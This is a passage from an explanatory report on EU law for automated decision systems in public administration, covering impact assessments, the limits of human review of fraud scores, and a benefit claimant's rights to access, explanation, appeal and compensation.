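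Human oversight does not solve this. A caseworker who dismisses a mistaken flag prevents a wrong decision, but she may already have asked a mother who sleeps in her flat. The office cannot reverse a needless check once it has asked such questions. The quarterly comparison reveals the gap but does not remove it. The remaining risk would look medium if the office averaged the four rows, but it is high for one of the rights when each is rated separately, and the office has to decide what to do about that.

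The city could choose 400 households to check at random. If 3% of all households have received too much, with no difference between groups, a random check would find about 12 of them, compared with the software's 100. It would also check 388 households that had not received too much, 88 more than the software does. But only about 58 of those 388 would be single-parent families. So the software is better for the city's budget and for most recipients, but worse for single-parent families, who have the least time to answer letters.

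The office could instead drop the ranking, compare every household's declared income with payroll records, and write only to those whose figures differ. This would miss some undeclared partners, but the office would give every family it contacts a concrete reason. It would have to test whether this method treats single parents more equally.

If the office still prefers the software, Article 27 does not forbid it, but other law may. The office would have to consult the data protection authority under the GDPR if its DPIA shows the same high risk. Under non-discrimination law, it would also need an objective justification for the unequal effect. Finding more overpayments could be part of that justification, but a court would want to know why the income comparison was not good enough.

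The office commits to repaying wrongly withheld money within five working days. It names the director who can switch the software off and sets a limit in advance. If single-parent families again make up more than 84 of the households wrongly flagged in a quarter, the software stops until the director has reviewed it. Without this limit, the comparison team would have to argue each time that a gap was too large.

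### How do the public and the people affected find out?

Before it uses the system, the office must register itself and its use of the system in the EU database. If the provider has not registered the system, the office may not use it. The office's entry links to the provider's entry and includes summaries of the FRIA's findings and of the DPIA. A journalist or a tenants' group could therefore learn that the city scores housing benefit recipients and read about the risk to single parents, but only in as much detail as the office's summaries give. Police and migration authorities register in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

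There is presumably nothing to register until December 2027, although the duty to register, read literally, has applied since August 2026. In the AI Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to register is in the fifth section, so it was not postponed, but the rules that make a system high-risk are in the first.

Few housing benefit recipients will see a database entry. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system from Annex III if it makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. According to the recitals, the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. The office should notify all 20,000 households, since the software scores each of them to decide whom to check. That includes the 19,600 it does not flag,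 whereas the people SyRI cleared never got such a notice.

The AI Act does not set a deadline for the notice. Under the GDPR, the office must inform people when it collects personal data from them, and generally within a month if it gets the data from another source, such as the tax authority, unless an exception applies. An authority that uses a high-risk system on its own staff must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

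### Will assessments become paperwork?

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written for public authorities by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against treating a FRIA as a checklist. The assessment should inform the decision to deploy and "not merely justify" it afterwards. A team that has already signed a contract with a supplier has an incentive to find the remaining risks acceptable, so in the housing example, the city should finish the test on past cases before it signs.

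The Spanish consumer group CECU thinks the law encourages empty assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The article's wording supports this criticism, because the deployer assesses itself and nobody has to check the result before the system starts.

Some organisations have the opposite complaint, that a FRIA is a bureaucratic burden. Mantelero replied in an interview with APDCAT that everyone is better off when technology respects fundamental rights. That is a reason to do an assessment well, but it does little to reassure someone who expects it to be done badly, and he conceded in the same interview that the result depends on the expert's skill and judgement. The design of his method may be a better reply. According to the University of Turin, as reported by Rijo, the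 Catalan use cases showed that assessors could avoid long checklists. A short form also makes it harder to hide one high rating among many low ones.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard, so member states' authorities may examine systems more rigorously before they use them. If that is right, a national government could require its agencies to publish the whole FRIA, or bring back the rule that a deployer with no plan for a serious risk must not start using the system. The argument is weaker for providers' duties, because the Act harmonises those fully so that companies can sell the same product across the EU.

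Even a careful assessment cannot reveal every problem before a system is used. Amsterdam had done both kinds of assessment for Smart Check and still found the reversed bias only in the pilot. An office that takes its FRIA seriously would add figures on bias after a few months of use, but Article 27 requires it to update the document only if it considers that something has changed.

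## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The housing office counted on its caseworkers to dismiss mistaken flags before they harmed anyone. Much of EU law rests on the same assumption, that a person will notice the machine's errors and prevent them from violating someone's rights. Article 14 of the AI Act depends on it, and the Court of Justice relied on it when it upheld the screening of air passengers. Researchers have tested the assumption on recruiters, bankers, doctors, civil servants and child welfare workers. They found that people catch some errors, but miss many and add some of their own.

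### Which assumptions does the EDPS reject?

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that often prove wrong. It focuses on real-time oversight, in which a reviewer can still step in before an output takes effect. The right-hand column applies each assumption to a benefits office.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions its designers expected | A new type of benefit makes ordinary income records look odd |
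| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It scores a claimant whose records conflict, and alerts nobody |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | After seeing a score of 82, a caseworker finds an ordinary bank statement suspicious |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | She accepts the score because a computer produced it |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | She fears the consequences if she dismisses a flag that turns out to be right |
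| People and machines work better together | Her prejudices add to the software's errors |
| Reviewers have the means to override | The screen shows the flag only after the payment has stopped |
| Explanations improve oversight | A tidy list of reasons makes a wrong score convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | The agency tests less because it expects staff to catch errors |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody has told her when she should disagree |
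| Reviewers are able to do it | After 80 correct flags, she barely looks at the next one |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | She is trying to meet a target for closed files |

The EDPS uses "fitting intentions" to mean that reviewers actively try to reduce the risks to the people affected. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, had the power and understanding to stop mistaken debt notices. But managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

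Cases like Robodebt show how oversight can fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers miss errors, because the EDPS chose cases in which oversight had failed.

### How did professionals handle a biased system?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest experiments on this question, run by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train software that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both characteristics.

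In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from the fair version of the software and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told the group using the generic version that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, a clearer warning than most caseworkers can expect.

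The professionals often ignored the software's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair version of the software than the generic one.

Yet the generic version changed whom the professionals chose. When working alone, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair version and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair version did not remove bias based on nationality.

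This result complicates any reliance on reviewers to think independently. The professionals could reject a good deal of biased advice and still pass on some of the bias across thousands of choices. Their own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with the software as without it.

In interviews, 13 of the participants said they represented their employer's point of view, and they were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Benefits caseworkers rarely get such feedback, because a family that repays money it never owed may look the same in the records as one that did owe it.

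The experiment has limits. The stakes were a few euros, and choosing between two applicants differs from deciding whether to drop a fraud flag.

### Do people trust the machine too much or too little?

Besides automation bias, reviewers may also show algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Gaudeul and colleagues thought the professionals in their study showed more algorithm aversion than automation bias.

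In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, however, participants followed a poor prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Reviewers who behave this way would override the machine less often for people from such minorities.

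The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias. This time the teacher's background made no difference. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently shaken the Dutch administration, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

More recent work also finds considerable distrust of AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples, and both samples rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission,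 in which people overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it.

Studies of doctors provide some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, reports that AI advice influenced people more when they were under time pressure. People with more professional experience relied on the advice less, but according to the study they may also ignore correct advice.

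The type of task may explain these differences. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do. The mammograms and the hiring experiment fit this pattern, but the identification task at the military academy does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A benefits agency cannot assume that its staff will err in one direction.

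### Do people and machines decide better together?

A reviewer who catches errors may still do harm if she also overturns correct results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

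The average combines two opposite effects. Where the AI alone did better than people, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. One research team had used the same interface and equally accurate software for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

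Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the machine. So a caseworker in a benefits office probably helps most when she can learn something the software cannot, for instance by phoning a claimant whose bank balance has jumped. She may add errors if she only looks at the same fields and guesses again.

Most of these experiments predate today's generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to conduct a review of experiments with generative AI and keep it up to date. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever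 did better alone, the people or the AI. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

These figures undermine the argument that a human reviewer must make a system safer because two checks are better than one. They do not settle whether an authority should keep human reviewers, because the experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and quality, not the right to be heard.

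### What happens in real offices?

Poland's employment offices used a profiling program from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The way the program presented its results made them hard to check. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so an adviser who spotted a mistake might have had good reason not to correct it.

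In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess a domestic violence victim's risk of further attacks. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not prove that officers trusted the system blindly.

The best field evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has used administrative records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

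A technical fault then caused some database queries to wrongly return zeros, so workers saw scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and could look up the underlying records themselves.

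The errors were often small, and the recalculated score was only an estimate of the risk to a child. The study therefore shows that workers noticed many miscalculations, but it does not show that they always made the right decision about the family. It also found that introducing the tool did not significantly widen or narrow the racial and socio-economic disparities examined.

Overrides can also widen such gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on American judges who used risk scores to decide whom to detain before trial. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a growing racial gap in detention.

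### Why does a low override rate prove so little?

An agency's records usually include the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that staff overturned. This rate doesn't measure how many errors staff corrected, although critics often treat a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, and staff overturn 50. The override rate is 5%, the same as in the VioGén audit, but staff could have corrected anywhere from none to 50 of the errors, depending on which recommendations they overturned.

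| | Every override is right | Overrides are unrelated to error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 50 | About 10 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | About 40 |
| Share of the 200 errors corrected | 25% | About 5% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 150 | About 230 |

At best, the staff correct a quarter of the errors. If their 50 overrides are unrelated to whether the software is wrong, about 10 will correct errors, because a fifth of all recommendations are wrong, and about 40 will introduce new ones. The office then makes more mistakes than the software would have made alone.

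The 5% override rate in this example looks poor only because we know that 200 recommendations were wrong. If 10 were wrong and staff overturned exactly those 10, the rate would be 1% and the oversight perfect. A high rate can also mislead, as in the hiring experiment, where the professionals departed from the advice very often and still passed on some of its bias.

To learn whether its staff catch the software's errors, an agency has to find the errors they did not overturn. It could draw a random sample of files, including those where the caseworker agreed with the software, and have a second person review them without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample would also reveal correct recommendations that staff had overturned.

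An agency could also plant errors. Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends this kind of technique because people lose concentration when real errors are rare. A benefits agency could put 40 invented files with mistaken flags into its caseworkers' queues. If they dismissed 30 of those flags, they would have caught 75% of the planted errors. Real errors may be harder to spot, so the agency should base the invented files on past complaints. It should also add some correct flags to check that staff are not dismissing everything.

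### Can oversight protect a bad system?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. His central objection, quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), is that such rules rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they cannot, having a reviewer reassures the public without protecting it. An authority that could not justify using a fraud score alone might get it approved by promising that a caseworker will make the final decision.

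Green also thought that oversight lets agencies avoid accountability for the harm their systems cause. When a wrong decision is discovered, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved it, even if she had five minutes to review the file and a manager who disliked overrides. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

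Green proposes instead that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not start until it had approval. The EDPS similarly recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. The AI Act requires less, since a fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how an agency will carry out human oversight but need not include any test of it.

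Defenders of oversight can reply that Green generalises from badly designed jobs. The Polish advisers lacked time, training and freedom to disagree, so their failure is weak evidence of how reviewers with all three would perform. Allegheny's call workers had their own information about each case and caught many wrong scores.

This is a good reply to the claim that oversight cannot work, but it barely weakens Green's proposal. An agency that has trained its reviewers and given them time should be able to pass a test with planted errors before it launches the system. The more serious problem is that a test can overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Reviewers who know researchers are watching may be more careful than they will be a year later with a backlog of 3,000 files, so the agency would have to repeat the test.

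Even good reviewers cannot fix a system that is unfair by design. Suppose a score rises whenever someone receives disability benefits. Each score may be exactly what the model was designed to produce, so a caseworker looking for mistakes will find none. The EDPS argues that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights rather than rely on someone to correct the results.

### Which conditions help reviewers?

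The EDPS recommends stable working conditions, enough time, training, clear interfaces, a second reviewer for important decisions, regular outside audits, and ways for affected people to report errors. The evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Enough time | Good evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI, in pathology and aviation; no figure for a benefits file |
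| Practice with the system's failures | Research cited by the EDPS found that it can reduce automation bias |
| Information besides the score | Allegheny's workers had it and caught many errors, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not isolate its effect |
| Accountability for the decision | Earlier experiments found less automation bias; fear of blame may also discourage overrides |
| Authority to disagree | Poland shows what can happen without it; Allegheny's staff overrode scores even when they needed approval |
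| Expertise | Mixed: experienced pathologists relied less on AI, but wrong advice misled radiologists at every level |
| Explanations of the output | Mixed |
| Separate tasks for person and machine | Linked to better results in the 2026 review, but not shown to cause them |

The evidence on AI explanations has shifted. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 review, people improved more with AI when it explained its output, though the researchers did not report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. The effect may depend largely on whether the advice is right. In a 2021 experiment cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and their choices got worse when incorrect advice came with a simple, readable explanation.

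Asking caseworkers to record their own view before they see the score takes little effort. The EDPS reports that this can reduce automation bias, and it also lets auditors measure how often caseworkers change their minds after seeing the score. If a caseworker first writes "no concerns" but changes her mind in nine out of ten cases after seeing a high score, the agency knows that the score is determining her decisions. It could not have learned this from the time stamps and override rate alone.

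Some bias is visible only across many files. To address it, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary of the hiring and lending study, recommends that organisations monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A caseworker in the housing office could then see that she dismisses half of the flags on couples but only a fifth of those on single mothers, and her manager could ask why.

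## What can a person do about a wrong automated decision?

The agency suspends the payments of the woman on sickness benefit whose fraud score is 82. It writes that it is checking her household and wants documents. She lives alone, but the housing register still lists her former partner at her flat, which he left in March, and the software has counted him as an undeclared second income. The agency mentions neither the register nor the software in its letter.

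### How does she find out about the score?

People cannot contest a score they don't know about, and the Dutch parents did not know about theirs. The agency's duties to inform people should help, but the duty to disclose the use of a high-risk AI system does not apply until December 2027, and the GDPR's duty to disclose automated decision-making is clear only for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An agency that regards its caseworkers as the decision-makers may, in good faith, leave the score out of its letters.

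Her best tool is an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR. It is free, she need not give a reason, and the agency normally has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. She should ask for a copy of all her data, including any score, and for the source of each item. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the Court of Justice confirmed that the right of access covers a profile the organisation itself produced. She can therefore ask for the score no matter who made the final decision.

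National law may restrict access, for instance to protect fraud investigations, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The bigger problem is that she has to think of asking, and most people who get a letter about their household will presumably just look for the documents.

### Which explanation can she demand?

She can learn little from the number 82 without an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR could entitle her to one, and so could the AI Act's new right, which the European Commission's *Article 86* reproduces in its current form.

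| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with or without AI | Decisions with such effects that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure; the person must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
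| If a caseworker really decides | The right generally falls away | The right remains |
| What the person learns | The logic involved, and the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The controller, meaning whoever determines why and how to process the data | The deployer |
| Exceptions | Restrictions in EU or national law; other people's rights and trade secrets, weighed case by case | Exceptions in EU or national law; no application where other EU law already provides the right |
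| Start | May 2018 | Formally August 2026, but probably December 2027 in practice |

Under the GDPR, the affected person learns how the software produced the score from her data. The explanation she gets under the AI Act covers what the agency did with the score, but may be rather vague about how the software produced it.

She can ask for an explanation without first proving what the caseworker did. She can request one under the GDPR and, in case the agency replies that a person decided, one under the AI Act as well. The agency would struggle to deny both, though it might try by answering that it relied mainly on the housing register. A recital of the AI Act describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but that word does not appear in Article 86 itself.

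AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it adds little to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The first point is less convincing for benefits offices, because if caseworkers consider each file properly, Article 86 may be the only one of the two rights that applies. The second is harder to answer, because if such a caseworker relies on a spreadsheet that does not count as AI, the claimant has neither right.

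The date when the right takes effect is also open to dispute. Article 86, like the duty to register, is outside the sections that lawmakers postponed. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. The claimant could therefore argue that she already has the right. The agency could reply, more convincingly, that no benefits software legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. It might not owe her an explanation under the Act until August 2030, because the European Parliament and Council kept the transitional rule for older systems in Article 111.

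### What counts as an explanation?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

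An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the company had explained enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. When CK sued, the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought the company should give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

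In February 2025, the Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that people have a real right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a score, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

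Suppose the agency suspends payments whenever a score exceeds 80, and the woman on sickness benefit asks why hers is 82. The Court's reasoning would apply to the agency's possible replies roughly as follows.

| The agency's reply | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| "Our system considers several factors and weights them equally." | No. She cannot tell which of her data it used or what difference they made. |
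| Forty pages of formulas | No. Hardly anyone could understand them. |
| "The supplier regards this as a trade secret." | No. An authority or court has to weigh that claim. |
| "We used your income, bank balance and address. The register lists a second adult at your flat. Without that entry, your score would have been 58." | Probably. She can see the mistake and knows which record to correct. |

The last reply is useful because it leads straight to the error, but it could also mislead. Her score might also have been 79 if she had not received disability benefits, which would point to possible discrimination, and the agency could have chosen to mention only the address. Both statements would be true, and the Court did not require an organisation to list every change that would have mattered.

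The Court also did not adopt the expert's list, so a claimant may get an explanation without the means to check it. The Court did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the good score it showed CK and the bad one behind the refusal, if the Vienna court confirms that the scores differed. But CK noticed the contradiction only because the two results were so far apart, and a plausible false explanation would be much harder to spot.

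Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the law protected its trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that an organisation making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret, because a member state may not fix the result of the balancing in advance. A confidentiality clause in a software supplier's contract is therefore not enough to let the agency withhold the information. However, the balancing starts only if the claimant files a complaint or a lawsuit. CK was still in court over the refusal of a €10 contract more than five years after the Austrian ruling in her favour.

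### Would the source code help?

Configuration errors in BOSCO, Spain's program for checking claims to discounted electricity, affected thousands of vulnerable people. A transparency foundation asked for the program's technical documents and source code. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the documents but not the code.

Two courts agreed with the council about the code. They considered it the state's intellectual property and feared that attackers could use it to reach connected databases, including tax and social security records. The ministry relied on a report by a senior government IT official, who warned that an attacker could study the code, find an unknown flaw and exploit it undetected. The second court added that BOSCO was only a tool, and that people could still challenge the decision it led to. The Civio foundation's *Transparency of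 public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called intellectual property an excuse for hiding how programs decide on people's rights.

Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for the foundation on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). After weighing the competing interests, the court ordered the state to give the foundation access to the source code, as Wisner Glusko reports in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*. The court also treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, not merely a principle for officials to consider.

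If the law gives a discount to everyone on a minimum pension, but a program checks only for retirement pensions, someone who reads the code can find the missing check and prove the mistake for everyone it affected, such as those on a widow's pension. They may not need the whole program. At the hearing, the foundation asked, as a fallback, for only the part that makes the decision, so that it could compare the criteria with the law.

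The code would not help the woman on sickness benefit much. It would show that a second adult raises the score, but not that the register still wrongly lists her former partner at her address. If the model was trained on past cases, the code may do little more than load a file of learned weights. Even with the weights, outsiders would need data on real outcomes to find out whether the agency wrongly flags disabled people more often than other people. A claimant with rent due also cannot wait almost seven years, which is how long the case in Spain took.

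### Who looks at her case again?

She should appeal as soon as she gets the letter, without waiting for a reply to her access request. In Germany, for example, she would generally have one month to object to a benefits decision, while the agency may lawfully take up to three months to send her data. If the appeal does not restore her payments in the meantime, she can ask a court for an interim order.

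A person who appeals can rely on the agency's duty to give reasons. This duty applies whether the agency used AI, a spreadsheet or a caseworker's memory, so it also covers people who have neither right to an explanation. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) discusses the concern that officials will give little more than the system's output as their reason. "The system flagged your file" is not a reason to stop a benefit, because no statute makes a low fraud score a condition of entitlement. If the agency instead tells a claimant that it believes another adult lives with her because the register lists him at her address, it has given a reason that she can disprove with his new lease.

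Some national rules are more demanding. Kastanas and Pavlidis describe a French rule under which an authority must explain how and to what extent an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used, where the data came from, and which parameters and operations it applied. The rule also covers algorithms that only assist an official, so French claimants already have much of what Article 86 promises. However, French law makes an exception for information that would hinder the search for offences, so a fraud department may be able to avoid the rule. In the Netherlands, the Council of State has held since 2017 that authorities must promptly disclose the basic choices behind an automated system, without waiting for a request.

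If the decision was solely automated, the claimant also has the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. The reviewer may see the same score of 82 that stopped the payments, and a reviewer with a backlog may defer to it. The GDPR does not expressly require the agency to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a view. The claimant's best chance is to send evidence that the software never had, because if she only states that she lives alone, the reviewer has just her word to weigh against the score.

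She also has to get the register corrected, or the software may flag her again after a caseworker restores her payments. Under the GDPR she can demand the correction, and the registry must then normally pass it on to the offices that received the old entry. She can ask the agency to stop using the entry while it checks whether the entry is accurate. She can also object to the scoring on grounds relating to her own situation, and the agency must then stop scoring her unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

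Someone whose former partner does still live with her is in a weaker position. Even if the agency selected her unlawfully, a court may uphold the decision because she was not entitled to the money.

### Which authorities can she complain to?

A complaint to the data protection authority is free. The authority can demand all the information it needs, including trade secrets, and can order the agency to answer her request, correct her data or stop the processing. It must tell her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months, and she can sue if it does not. The authority cannot restore her benefit or award her compensation, so the complaint does not replace the appeal.

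The right to complain about a breach of the AI Act is weaker, because it does not entitle the claimant to a decision on her own case. Under *Article 85*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority, which takes the complaint into account in its supervision. This may suit campaign groups better, since an organisation can complain without first finding an affected person. In the European Commission's *Recital 170*, the lawmakers explain that EU and national law already provide effective remedies, which the new right does not affect. This seems optimistic for a claimant who cannot discover that a system scored her.

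Article 77 of the AI Act could help her indirectly, through public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality body. The AI Omnibus changed how these bodies get information, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows by comparing the old and new wording. Previously, they could request documentation on high-risk systems in Annex III. Now they can get any information or documentation under the Act that they need for their work, but they get it through the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide it without undue delay and obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The bodies keep their powers under other laws, so one that can already question the agency directly may continue to do so.

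If the documents do not settle whether the agency has violated someone's rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body might have testers run 1,000 pairs of invented files that are identical except for disability benefits and compare the scores, which no individual claimant could do. Such a test would be especially valuable in a case about ethnic discrimination, where EU law requires the agency to disprove discrimination once the claimant has shown facts that suggest it. Those facts are usually about other people, and an access request covers only the claimant's own data.

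However, she cannot force an equality body to act, and confidentiality rules may prevent it from showing her what it finds. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government information page, explains that the supervisory powers of these bodies must come from national law, so Article 77 gives better information to bodies that already have powers but does not give enforcement powers to an advisory office. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, from Ireland's human rights commission, called for changes so that such bodies could promptly obtain, understand and use the documentation. The adopted article requires the documentation to be in accessible language and a machine-readable format, but sets no deadline in days.

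### Can she get compensation?

A manual for companies from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) says that people often need an explanation of a decision before they can claim compensation or go to court. The explanation is only the first step in proving a claim. Suppose an agency withheld €900 a month from a woman for two months. If her appeal succeeds, she gets the €1,800 back. But she may also have paid €75 in overdraft charges and spent weeks afraid of losing her flat, and she would need to claim damages for those.

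Article 82 of the GDPR covers both financial loss and distress. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that the claimant must prove damage and show that the breach caused it, although the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The bank charges are easier to prove than fear, particularly for someone who was already ill, and the agency may argue that it would have checked her anyway. The agency does not have to pay if it shows that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

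She may not know whom to sue. The registry kept the wrong entry, the supplier designed the score and the agency stopped the payments, and each can blame the others. Kastanas and Pavlidis note similar confusion in Britain in 2020, when an algorithm lowered thousands of students' exam grades and people disagreed over whether the government, the regulator or the developers were responsible. EU law also allows claims against the state, but only for a sufficiently serious breach that directly caused the loss.

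In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would probably not have helped this claimant anyway if a caseworker signed the suspension after considering the score, because it was not meant to cover damage caused by a person's own assessment when the AI system had only given advice.

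A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defects, without proof of fault. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. It does not cover missed benefit payments, though she might have a claim against the supplier if a defect in its software had caused her a medically recognised psychological illness.

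## Where does the protection stop, and is product-safety law suited to fundamental rights?

The AI Act does not cover some of the systems that states use. For others, it keeps information from the public or delays the Act's obligations by years. People affected by these systems have to rely on other laws, which fill some of the gaps better than others.

| Limit of the AI Act | Example | What still protects people |
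|---|---|---|
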